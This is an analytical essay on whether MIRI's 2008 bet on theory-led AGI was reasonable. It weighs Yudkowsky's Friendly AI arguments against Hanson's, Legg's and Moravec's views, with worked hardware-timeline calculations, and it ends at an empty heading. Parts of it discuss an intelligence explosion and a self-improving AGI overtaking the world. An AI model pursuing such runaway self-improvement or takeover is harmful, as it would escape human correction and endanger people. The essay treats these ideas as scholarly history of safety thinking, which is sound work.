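# Was It Reasonable in 2008 to Bet on Principled AGI?

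## The bet on principled AGI in 2008 and the views it competed with

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, unlike a program that only plays chess. Nobody had built one by 2008, and most academic AI researchers avoided the subject. The few people who worked towards AGI or wrote about it disagreed about what was missing. On the insight-driven view, the main obstacle was that nobody knew what intelligence consists of, and faster computers would not supply the answer. On the compute-driven view, growth in computing power mainly decided when AGI would arrive, because adequate programs would follow once hardware became cheap.

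Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, took the insight-driven view. So did the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the small nonprofit he co-founded in 2000, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Institute bet on principled AGI, meaning AGI designed from an explicit theory of intelligence, so that its builders know why it works. Today's leading AI systems are instead large neural networks that their makers only partly understand. Whether the Institute made a mistake in 2008 or a reasonable bet that lost depends on what exactly the bet was and what the evidence supported then.

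A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The result is a long list of numbers that may work very well even though no one can tell from them why. Engineers measure computing power in operations per second, where an operation is one elementary step such as adding two numbers. A good desktop computer in 2008 could perform tens of billions per second. Moore's law is the observed industry trend that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It had held for four decades, and forecasters used it to estimate when computers would match the human brain.

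### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

The Institute's founding worry came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine clever enough to improve its own design would find further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) later gave the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an event. Yudkowsky called the remedy "Friendly AI", a term that covered both an AI created with specified, benevolent motivations and the techniques needed to create one. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length attempt, described design features for a benevolent mind. A year later, his *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) divided general intelligence into five levels, from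 code through sensory modalities, concepts and thoughts up to deliberation. This was plainly theory-led design, because the account of the mind came before the program.

The main source for Yudkowsky's position in 2008 is his book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He circulated it as a draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) before it was published in Oxford University Press's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). His reasoning starts from ordinary engineering. No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they restrict themselves to designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can design a bridge that she knows will carry at least 30 tons without being able to predict what load any possible structure would carry.

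A self-improving AI makes this harder, since the builders must vouch for every later version as well as the first. Yudkowsky pointed to how chip makers checked designs with 155 million transistors. A human engineer picks the intermediate steps of a mathematical proof that the design is correct, one program fills in the details, and a second, much simpler program checks each step. A proof of ten billion steps is then as reliable as a proof of ten. An AI that could both invent changes to itself and prove things about them might keep its goals stable through a long series of rewrites. People who speak of "provably" Friendly AI usually mean this kind of proof, which would show only that the AI's goals are preserved. Whether the goals were good to begin with is a separate problem, which Yudkowsky discussed as "philosophical failure". He offered the method as one possible route and did not work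 it out.

His more combative statements appeared on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson. In *Artificial Addition*, a parable of November 2007, Yudkowsky imagined people who can add by instinct without knowing how they do it. Their calculators rely on a huge table of sums typed in by experts, and return an error for two hundred plus two hundred. The leading authorities think it will take a century before a machine adds as well as a twelve-year-old. The proposals for building such a machine resemble the AI proposals of the day. One speaker uses Moore's law to predict that machine arithmetic will arrive in a particular half-hour in April 2031. Another wants to scan a brain neuron by neuron, and a third wants to train neural networks that will do sums without their creators ever understanding how. Yudkowsky presents all of these as ways to avoid the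 one thing needed, which is to find out what addition is.

Yudkowsky also had a real example to go with the fable. Suppose a burglar alarm goes off and you conclude that there was probably a burglar. Then you hear of a small earthquake nearby, and you withdraw the conclusion. Classical logic cannot represent this, because in it a new fact never cancels an old inference. Researchers spent years patching logic to allow it. Judea Pearl explained why the patches had failed and got the right answer compactly with graphical models, which represent causes and effects as a network of probabilities. Yudkowsky expected AGI to need more insights of that kind.

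### Three claims inside one bet

Readers of these texts, friendly and hostile, tend to treat them as a single doctrine. They contain at least three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false:

- AGI will come from a theory of intelligence. This is a forecast.
- Only an AGI built from such a theory would be safe. This is a conditional, and it is silent on which kind of AGI will arrive first.
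- A small group should therefore work on the theory. This is a decision, and it depends on stakes and alternatives as well as on probabilities.

Yudkowsky's confidence in the forecast varied with the genre. *Artificial Addition* leaves almost no room for doubt. It ends with the lesson that clever strategies for getting around one's own ignorance backfire, and it includes the sentence "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." Taken literally, that sentence rules out building AGI by training something one does not understand.

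Yudkowsky's chapter does not rule out AGI built without deep theory. He dismissed the common belief that large computers are the enabling factor for AI, and suggested that futurists talk about hardware because it is easy to plot on a graph. But he also proposed that researchers need less understanding as their hardware improves, so Moore's law steadily lowers the barrier to AGI without deep theory. In the extreme case, natural selection produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error, with no understanding at all. He thought that brute force would remain difficult, and he doubted that a thousand times more hardware would produce anything like a thousand times more intelligence, though he added that such doubt was unreliable without a calculation behind it. He even described how things would go wrong, with researchers accumulating working algorithms and assembling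 an intelligent program without a deep grasp of how the whole of it operates.

So he allowed that large computing power could produce AGI without understanding. He gave no probability for it in either the chapter or the parable, so anyone judging him has to infer from tone how much weight he put on each route. The chapter is the better guide, because it is the more careful text and because he counted every increase in available computing power as a net harm, which he would have had no reason to do if he thought the brute-force route impossible.

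Yudkowsky was much firmer about safety. He argued that more hardware makes it easier to combine poorly understood techniques that work, but does nothing to make the result benevolent. He could accept failing at AGI or succeeding at both AGI and Friendliness, but he wanted to avoid AGI without Friendliness, which Moore's law made easier to reach. He thought neural networks were too opaque for building Friendly AI. He added that ignorance of how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, provided the builders know they are ignorant, but that mistakenly believing the AI will be friendly is.

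If only principled AGI is safe, then any reason to think that AGI will come from brute force is a reason for more alarm. It does not by itself show that theoretical work is pointless. Someone could put the chance of principled AGI arriving first at one in ten and still want people working on it.

Yudkowsky's case for the decision was compatible with low odds. He called a sharp jump in AI ability at some point the dominant probability, but refused to give narrow confidence intervals. If such a jump came, the first AGI to make it would settle the outcome, so that AGI would have to be Friendly. A single competent group could in principle achieve this without persuading the rest of the world. If no jump came, he thought the preparatory work would still leave people better off. Citing a rule of thumb that outstanding work in any field takes at least ten years of preparation, he concluded that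 researchers had to begin training long before anyone urgently needed them. He wanted multi-year grants for promising young scientists who had come to the problem unprompted, and considerably more funding than existed. But he opposed a Manhattan Project because he predicted that a sudden hundred million dollars would cause a thousand scientists to rewrite their grant proposals and would yield mostly false solutions.

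The same chapter closes with the statement that people "must" create AI as "the exact application of an exact art", which is a demand rather than a forecast. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he justified the Institute's mission on the grounds that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own, so someone had to do it. He did not mention theory winning the race to AGI as part of that reason.

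### Moravec, Kurzweil, Legg and Hanson

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the senior figure on the compute-driven side. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), he estimated how many operations per second would match a human brain and used the trend in hardware to predict when machines would reach that speed. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, brought the same kind of argument to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Both men thought that a fast computer would also need the right software to think, but they claimed that the software would not lag far behind the hardware. Kurzweil expected brain scans to reveal the necessary methods, and Moravec expected researchers to find them once they had machines powerful enough for their experiments.

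Shane Legg finished a doctorate on machine superintelligence in 2008 and co-founded DeepMind two years later. He is the most interesting of the three for judging the bet because he shared much of Yudkowsky's concern about safety. He expected faster computers and discoveries in neuroscience to bring AGI within a couple of decades. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how he had come to admit that he did not yet know how to build a safe AGI. Legg replied in the comments that the plan seemed to be to solve Friendliness first and build the AGI afterwards. He thought this was risky because people who work on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things, and because solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the Institute was unlikely to be first. In a second comment, he wrote that the Institute was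 one small group among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods.

Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness problems are AGI problems with many of the possible solutions ruled out as unstable. Other AGI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had worked out, and he saw their projects as automatic killers. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he had already responded to people who say that delay hands victory to less careful rivals. He suspected that they could vividly imagine losing a race but not killing six billion people by their own error. He admitted that he had once talked the same way.

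That is a strong reply to anyone who proposes dropping safety in order to win, but it doesn't answer Legg's point about the odds. If the careful group will almost certainly finish late, its care protects nobody unless the group that finishes first uses its results. Legg had given a reason to doubt that results obtained without a design to work from would fit the first group's design. They disagreed about the forecast and the decision, but hardly at all about whether a carelessly built AGI would be dangerous.

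Hanson disagreed for different reasons. In November and December 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias* over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world, a scenario nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, including guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He then turned to the nearest real case, Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had the key ideas years before anyone else, yet his team did not become wildly productive. It lost most of its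 funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are rarely enough. Most tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate slowly in a large community of builders and users. He thought the same was true of minds, and expected a capable AI to need many specialised parts and a lot of accumulated knowledge rather than one decisive architecture. His view differed from both the insight-driven and compute-driven views as their usual defenders held them. He agreed with Yudkowsky that knowledge was missing, but if that knowledge consisted of thousands of small pieces, a small group of theorists was badly placed to find it.

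Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to locating their disagreement. Hanson listed factors that decide how far one competitor can pull ahead of the others, including "lumpy design", or how much quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added some of his own, chiefly how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability. He used this to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's 1960s engineering team did not. The question of how lumpy intelligence is remained open. The example of Engelbart's team cannot settle it, because his tools improved the work of human minds without changing the minds themselves.

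### Which evidence counts

Only evidence that was public by the end of 2008 can bear on whether any of these people judged well at the time. A bet at even odds that a die will not show a six is a good bet even if a six comes up. Anyone who knows an outcome is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think it was more predictable than it was. The success of neural networks since 2008 shows which forecast came true, but not how strongly the earlier evidence supported that forecast.

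Evidence counts here if it was available in 2008, even if the source we cite was published later. The posts from November and December 2008 count, although the book that collects them is from 2013. The book also includes a transcript of a 2011 in-person debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which counts only where it restates an argument or reports a fact already available in 2008.

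## Forecasts from the growth of computing power

Computing power was the only ingredient of AI that forecasters in 2008 could plot over a whole century. To predict when AGI would arrive, they first estimated brain-equivalent computing, the number of operations per second needed to match what a human brain does. They then extended the hardware trend to find the year when a machine of a chosen price would reach that number, and added the time they thought the software would take.

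Suppose a machine performs C operations per second today, machines of the same price double in speed every d years, and matching a brain takes B operations per second. A machine of that price will match the brain after d × log₂(B/C) years, where the logarithm is the number of doublings from C to B. If the software takes a further S years, AGI arrives after d × log₂(B/C) + S years. Forecasters got decent values for C and d from price records, but their values for B differed by a factor of ten thousand, and they guessed S.

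### What a brain is worth in operations

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood what the retina does, and roboticists had written programs that do much the same thing. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ (a billion) instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) instructions per second.

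Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children*, he had started from the same retina and reached 10¹³. Moravec (2004) explained the change in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a short history of his own forecasts. He had scaled by the number of neurons in the 1980s, but switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The choice of scale matters even more than the tenfold difference between his two estimates suggests. By his 1998 figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by count alone would yield only 10¹².

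Moravec also checked his figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² operations per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that fraction, and assuming a different one could have made almost any result fit. Hearing offers a better check. In a 2005 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom noted that estimates based on programs that replicate early auditory processing also give about 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain.

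Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, took Moravec's figure as his lower bound and calculated an upper bound from the brain's parts. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second, and 5 bits per signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together, so their signals are partly redundant. Kurzweil's figure in *The Singularity Is Near* was 10¹⁶, between Bostrom's bounds.

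The low and high estimates assume different amounts of understanding. Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second allows 1,000 for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate one. His estimate assumed efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons, and writing such a program requires knowing what those neurons accomplish together. Engineers knew this for edge detection, but not for most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where the higher mental functions mainly reside. Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can work out these shortcuts without first building a whole artificial brain, they will arrive too late to help build it. The high estimate, 10¹⁷, assumes that the programmer simulates neurons one by one, which requires knowing less about what they achieve. So a forecaster who picked the low figure had already assumed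 some of the insight that Yudkowsky thought was missing.

### From the trend to a year

Moravec found that computer capacity had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to use one to imitate a single human when millions of humans were available cheaply. He instead dated AGI by when humanlike machines would make economic sense, which he expected in the 2020s, once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

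Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. He expected the fastest machine to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether speed doubled every 12 or 18 months. He allowed up to another ten years before AI researchers could use machines that fast.

Kurzweil, like Moravec, estimated how much computing power $1,000 would buy. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. He predicted that a machine would be able to pass as human in conversation in 2029.

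Anyone could repeat the calculation in 2008. A high-end graphics card had a peak speed of about 10¹² operations per second. This roughly agrees with Legg's figure of about 10¹³ for a PC with two such cards at the end of 2009, though if anything it is a little low. Moravec's later estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴, is a hundred times higher, which is 6.6 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, a single card would reach it in ten years, in about 2018. Reaching Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ would take 13.3 doublings, until about 2028. The table repeats the calculation for other brain estimates and doubling times.

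| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2021 | 2028 | 2035 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2025 | 2033 | 2041 |

At the middle rate, needing ten times as much computing power delays the forecast date by only five years. Two forecasters could disagree a thousandfold about the brain's computing power and still give dates just 15 years apart, which made the method look more reliable than its inputs. Spending ten times as much likewise brings the date forward by five years. A laboratory that bought a hundred graphics cards in 2008 immediately had a nominal 10¹⁴ operations per second, although cards that must keep exchanging data run well below their combined peak.

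These dates are for running a finished mind, but a machine that learns also has to acquire its knowledge. A computer as fast as a brain would need twenty years to go through twenty years of experience. Doing it in one year would require a computer twenty times as fast, which means another 4.3 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that takes six and a half years and moves the dates of 2018 and 2028 to roughly 2024 and 2034. These later dates allow for only one attempt, and researchers usually need many.

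The forecasters had no curve to extend for software, and they did not derive their estimates of its delay from the hardware data. Bostrom expected programmers to copy the brain's learning rules, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in fifteen years, by 2012. Kurzweil expected the software a few years after the hardware. Moravec allowed much longer, though he is often remembered only for his hardware date. In *Rise of the Robots*, a popular article from about the same time as his 1998 paper, he expected robots with 10¹⁴ operations per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years or more after his date for cheap hardware. In March 2008, Bostrom added a postscript saying that he had only outlined a case for early superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds, and that he himself put its chance by 2033 below 50%.

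### Legg's date of 2025

Legg (2009) wrote in a December blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that he had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. His most likely year was still about 2025, but his mean was 2028 because he gave some weight to the years between 2030 and 2040. He put a 90% probability on the period from 2018 to 2036. Carl Shulman immediately challenged this range in the comments.

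He no longer thought hardware was the obstacle. The main question, he wrote, was "whether we can find the right algorithms". More computing power would still help, because researchers could use it to search for algorithms and could get by with less efficient ones. His view was closer to Yudkowsky's than the label "compute-driven" suggests, but he expected the missing knowledge to come from neuroscience and machine learning.

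Neuroscientists had found that the brain uses something like temporal difference learning, a known technique in which a program keeps correcting its predictions of future reward. Legg took this as a hint that the technique belonged in a working AGI. He argued that each such hint narrows a set of possible designs known to include at least one that works. But he doubted that neuroscientists studying the cortex would help AGI builders much for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would build something that could do the cortex's job. His candidates included deep belief networks, a kind of neural network with many layers.

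Legg published this forecast at the end of 2009 and said that a year of exposure to neuroscience had clarified his thinking. He had held the date of 2025 for a decade, so it can represent his view in 2008, but the range and much of the reasoning are from 2009.

### Whether the trend would last

The later dates in the table depend on the hardware trend continuing for another twenty or thirty years. Bostrom would not rely on Moore's law beyond about 2012, although he knew of no particular reason for it to stop then. Moravec was more confident because he had seen similar worries before. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about three micrometres wide, experienced engineers published arguments that chips could not shrink much further. They argued that light waves were too coarse to draw finer lines, that stray atoms would spoil the smallest components, and that the chips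 would overheat. Manufacturers solved all of these problems, often with methods that had existed in research laboratories for years, and progress sped up.

By 2008 chip makers had stopped raising clock speeds, because the heat became unmanageable, and were putting more processors on each chip instead. This does little for a program that must run its steps in order, but it greatly helps brain-like computing, since a brain consists of billions of slow units working at once. Bostrom had proposed in 2000 that forecasters track how much computing a fixed sum buys rather than the speed of one processor. On that measure, a forecaster in 2008 had good grounds to expect another ten years of growth and weaker grounds to expect twenty or thirty.

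### Why faster computers had not already produced AI

In 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which exceeded Moravec's estimate for a human brain and fell within the dates Bostrom had given for the best supercomputer. Bostrom noted this in his 2005 postscript and observed that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. If AGI required only enough hardware, it should have been close.

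Moravec had already answered this objection. He argued that nobody was going to use such machines for AI, and that AI researchers had spent most of their history on very slow ones. Between 1960 and 1990, computing power in general grew a hundred thousandfold, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) because budgets per researcher shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. In the 1960s, a machine that provided 1 MIPS or less cost millions of dollars. By the early 1980s researchers got that power from a $100,000 minicomputer, a few years later from a $10,000 workstation, and in 1990 from a $1,000 personal computer. On Moravec's scale, even 100 MIPS just matches a housefly. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, transcribe speech and drive vehicles across country.

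This is a good reply to anyone who took fifty years of disappointment as proof that AGI was centuries away. Researchers had never tried to build a human-level mind with human-level hardware, so their failures were little evidence of what would happen when they did. The history is weaker evidence for the compute-driven view. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's own doctoral adviser, held that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Thirty years of failure at 1 MIPS are what one would expect whether Moravec was right about hardware or McCarthy was right about theory. The 1990s provide some evidence for Moravec's view, because progress sped up when computers got faster. But researchers also had better learning methods and more data by then, and the successes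 were all on narrow tasks.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky attacked the method itself, in an imagined argument with the Moravec of 1988. He argued that the date of AGI depends on the computing power available each year, the growth of knowledge about minds and algorithms, and the amount of computing an AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but they cannot plot the second and know almost nothing about the third. As knowledge grows, the requirement falls, and AGI becomes possible when the available computing power meets it. A graph of computing power alone therefore cannot show when that will happen.

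On this argument, the brain is one data point about a design that nobody intends to copy exactly. Engineers who understood intelligence could build it with less computing than the brain uses, because evolution produces clumsy designs and computer chips can perform millions of steps in sequence for each step a neuron takes. Without any such understanding, they might have to rerun evolution. Yudkowsky recalled someone calculating in about 2006 that evolution had used some 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain. Moravec's number lies somewhere between these extremes, and the difference between them comes from how well the engineers understand intelligence.

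Yudkowsky also argued that the same reasoning would justify an absurd forecast based on electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that AGI will use electricity differently from a brain, so matching the brain's power consumption is no basis for a forecast. It will also use computation differently, so he concluded that matching the brain's operations is no better a basis.

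He published this in 2021, but the main argument doesn't depend on anything discovered after 2008. His chapter on global risk had already said that better hardware reduces how much understanding is needed. The objection is right about precise dates. Because two of the three quantities are unknown, the hardware data give no reason to favour 2025 over 2015 or 2045.

The comparison with watts goes too far, however, because more computing had often made AI programs more capable, whereas more electricity does not in itself do so. Drawing on thirty years of computer vision, Moravec estimated that a program could track a white line at about 1 MIPS, follow a patch of grey at 10 and follow a road at 100. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Shulman argued that forecasters should give computing the most weight when explaining progress, because over the history of AI it had grown by many orders of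 magnitude and research labour by only a few. Another commenter correctly replied that even a constant number of researchers produces a growing stock of algorithms, because discoveries accumulate. The slow growth in labour therefore does not show that knowledge mattered less.

The imaginary Moravec's one strong answer in the dialogue is that evolution found general intelligence blindly with a certain amount of hardware, so human engineers with the same amount should manage it before long. Yudkowsky replies that the same theory implies that computers should already match the vision and agility of spiders. People could check this in 2008. A version of Moravec's calculation quoted in the Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* puts personal computers of that year at about the level of a brain weighing a tenth of a gram, far larger than a spider's. Robots could follow roads and find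 their way around warehouses, but none had a spider's all-round competence. Poor bodies and sensors could explain some of that gap, but the rest suggests that the software delay, S, was long even for simple animals.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec forecasts human-level AI for about 2010. Readers objected and quoted *Mind Children*, where Moravec wrote that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. They also cited a passage that puts human equivalence forty years away, in 2028. The quotations support the readers, because the 2010 date was for expensive hardware that Moravec no longer expected anyone to devote to AI. Moravec recalled in 2004 that his 1970s forecasts had assumed first a project costing a few billion dollars and then a supercomputer. By the mid-1980s he thought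 even an AI supercomputer was unlikely, and he forecast 10¹³ operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.

Yudkowsky did credit Moravec with nearly the right year for the supercomputer, which Yudkowsky dated to 2008, but it came sooner. Moravec noted in 2004 that several machines had already passed 10¹³, and that Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. By 2008 Moravec had a good record on hardware, and his forecast about intelligence was not yet due. Yudkowsky's main objection still holds after the correction, since it applies to 2030 as much as to 2010.

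### Timing and route

A forecaster who accepted all of these criticisms could still use hardware growth to estimate timing. Suppose she believed that the first AGI would need between 10¹² and 10²⁴ operations per second, gave equal weight to each factor of ten, and ignored any growth in knowledge. Computing power that started at one graphics card in 2008 and doubled every 18 months would cover two of those twelve factors of ten per decade, so she would give AGI about one chance in six of arriving in each decade. If she thought the requirement was probably near the brain estimates, she would put much more of the probability between 2010 and 2035. The computing available to ordinary researchers was about to pass through the range of those estimates for the first time, which made the coming decades unlike the previous five. That was a reason to take the possibility of AGI within thirty years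 seriously, and to distrust any forecast of a specific year.

The hardware trend is weaker evidence about which route would lead to AGI. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online extract from *Robot*, wrote that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power". Even if that is true, faster machines help every kind of researcher, including theorists, who can use them to test ideas. But they help crude methods more, because those work only once computing is plentiful. A method based on deep understanding may work on modest hardware, so it could succeed as soon as somebody has the idea. Each year without the idea therefore shifted the odds towards crude methods, which is the effect of Moore's law that Yudkowsky feared.

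Moravec's more direct evidence about the route to AGI came from how programmers worked as their machines improved. He reported that the best vision programs were carefully written by hand at 1 MIPS, but that at 100 MIPS programs had so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure set them better than an overworked programmer could. Programs that read printed text had changed in the same way. The good ones of the late 1980s used hand-made detectors for parts of letters and learned very little, while the best of the late 1990s learned everything from examples. He expected large computers at the factory to learn from big collections of examples under human supervision, and manufacturers to copy the results into many cheap robots. He also expected programmers to lose their understanding of how a working program operates, as its memory fills with more detail than they can take in.

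This forecast that training would produce AGI was public ten years before 2008, and it rested on a real pattern. The pattern came from perception, where examples are plentiful and a program can succeed without reasoning, so extending it to general intelligence was a large step. Bostrom had some biological evidence for that step. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features, and people blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. He inferred that the cortex relies on a few general learning rules, perhaps only two or three, rather than a huge inherited design. If so, AGI builders would not have to write most of a mind by hand. They would still have to find the rules, and in 2008 a theorist could reasonably hope to find them.

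## Evidence from theory and argument

Because the hardware trend is weak evidence about the route to AGI, people who bet on a theory of intelligence had to argue for that bet. Yudkowsky did so in *Artificial Addition* and in three blog posts from November and December 2008. He claimed that a machine that resembles a brain in one respect need not share its intelligence, that builders who don't understand intelligence cannot expect more computing power to make up for their ignorance, and that people can gain that understanding. Other theorists had meanwhile worked out what an ideally intelligent agent would do with unlimited computing power. Their work bears mostly on whether there was a theory of intelligence to find.

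### Resemblance to the brain

In *Failure By Analogy* (2008), Yudkowsky described an alchemist who tries in vain to turn lead into gold by coating it with lemon glaze, because the glaze and gold are both yellow. He thought people made the same mistake when they expected intelligence from neural networks because brains are also large parallel networks. The networks of the day had little in common with biological neurons beyond looking like webs, and one could just as well have compared them to an earthworm's brain. Perhaps brains owe their abilities to long natural selection, and are made of neurons only because evolution had no better material.

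His model of good reasoning was the Wright brothers. Early inventors copied the flapping of birds and failed to fly. He was fairly confident that the Wrights calculated beforehand that their aircraft would fly, and the calculation would have come out the same if birds had never existed. He wanted anyone who claimed that 10¹⁷ operations per second would yield a mind to explain, without pointing to the brain, why computing power should have anything to do with intelligence.

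This argument is logically correct, but a forecaster needs probabilities, and a resemblance can make an outcome more probable without proving it. Birds were excellent evidence that something heavier than air could fly, and fair evidence that wings were worth trying. Readers made similar points in the comments on the post. One asked whether Yudkowsky was simply recommending better analogies, and another called analogies great generators of guesses. The strength of such evidence depends on how deep the resemblance goes. Neural networks and brains both store what they learn in the strengths of connections, which they adjust through experience. This is more than a surface similarity, but nobody knew in 2008 whether it was the one that mattered.

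Another reader pointed out that neuroscientists understood how the retina and the hearing areas process signals, and that simulations of those areas behaved as expected. The reader concluded that an accurate enough simulation of a whole brain should be intelligent. Yudkowsky agreed that such a project would succeed eventually, but he doubted that anyone had yet reproduced a useful biological function just by copying neurons exactly, without understanding what they did together. This was a good point, because the programs behind Moravec's retina estimate came from people who knew what the retina computes. The successes in imitating parts of the brain were therefore better evidence for an approach based on understanding than for blind copying.

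The earthworm comparison supports his argument less. An earthworm's nervous system also consists of neurons, and people are smarter either because they have vastly more neurons or because natural selection wired them better. If the number of neurons explains most of the difference, the comparison is an argument for building larger networks.

### Building without understanding

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), which Yudkowsky wrote during his debate with Hanson, lists five plans for AGI. Four are the parable's plans for addition, applied to intelligence: run neural networks on a brain-sized computer, type in common-sense facts, scan a brain, or evolve the machine. The fifth is to wait for the Internet to become complex enough to think. He compared supporters of such plans to alchemists, who memorised what acids do and thought the philosopher's stone was merely difficult to make,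 without noticing that they lacked chemistry. He argued that such people mistake their ignorance for a property of the problem and conclude that intelligence is inherently chaotic. They also have no grounds for optimism, because they can't describe the steps that lead from their design to the result.

He then conceded that scanning and evolution "will eventually work" if someone pursues them long enough with enough resources, though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets. This contradicts the claim in *Artificial Addition* that an idea won't work until you know it will. After this concession, his argument is about the time and resources these methods need and whether confidence in them is justified, rather than whether they can work.

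Yudkowsky conceded that understanding intelligence isn't necessary for building it, because evolution produced people without understanding anything, as he had already granted in his chapter on global risk. How much this should encourage builders without a theory depends first on how much computation evolution needed. Yudkowsky recalled a figure of 10⁴³ operations for the whole of evolution. If the speed of a graphics card kept doubling every 18 months from 10¹² operations per second in 2008, a single card could not do that much work in a year until about 2125, and a million cards could not until about 2095. One reader objected that Yudkowsky underrated evolution, because recombining the genes of two parents lets offspring take much larger steps through the space of designs than single mutations do. Yudkowsky replied that he had gone by the time evolution took on Earth, which already includes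 whatever sex contributed.

Evolution's success on Earth is also weak evidence that it reliably produces intelligence, because anyone who asks how intelligence arose must live on a planet where it did, even if evolution fails on nearly all the others. The physicist Brandon Carter made this point in 1983, and Yudkowsky allows for it with his quintillion planets. But crows and octopuses evolved a good deal of problem-solving ability separately from apes, so at least part of the path to human intelligence was not a fluke.

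Researchers in 2008 had an alternative to rerunning evolution or possessing a full theory of the mind. They could train neural networks by backpropagation, which works out how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly, starting from the output and working back layer by layer. Training then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. A blind search would need a separate run to test each of a million weights, whereas backpropagation gets the same information about all of them with about as much computation as a few runs. The amount of computation evolution used is therefore a poor guide to how much learning needs, and the case against building without understanding needs a separate argument about learning.

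### Understanding the learner and understanding what it learns

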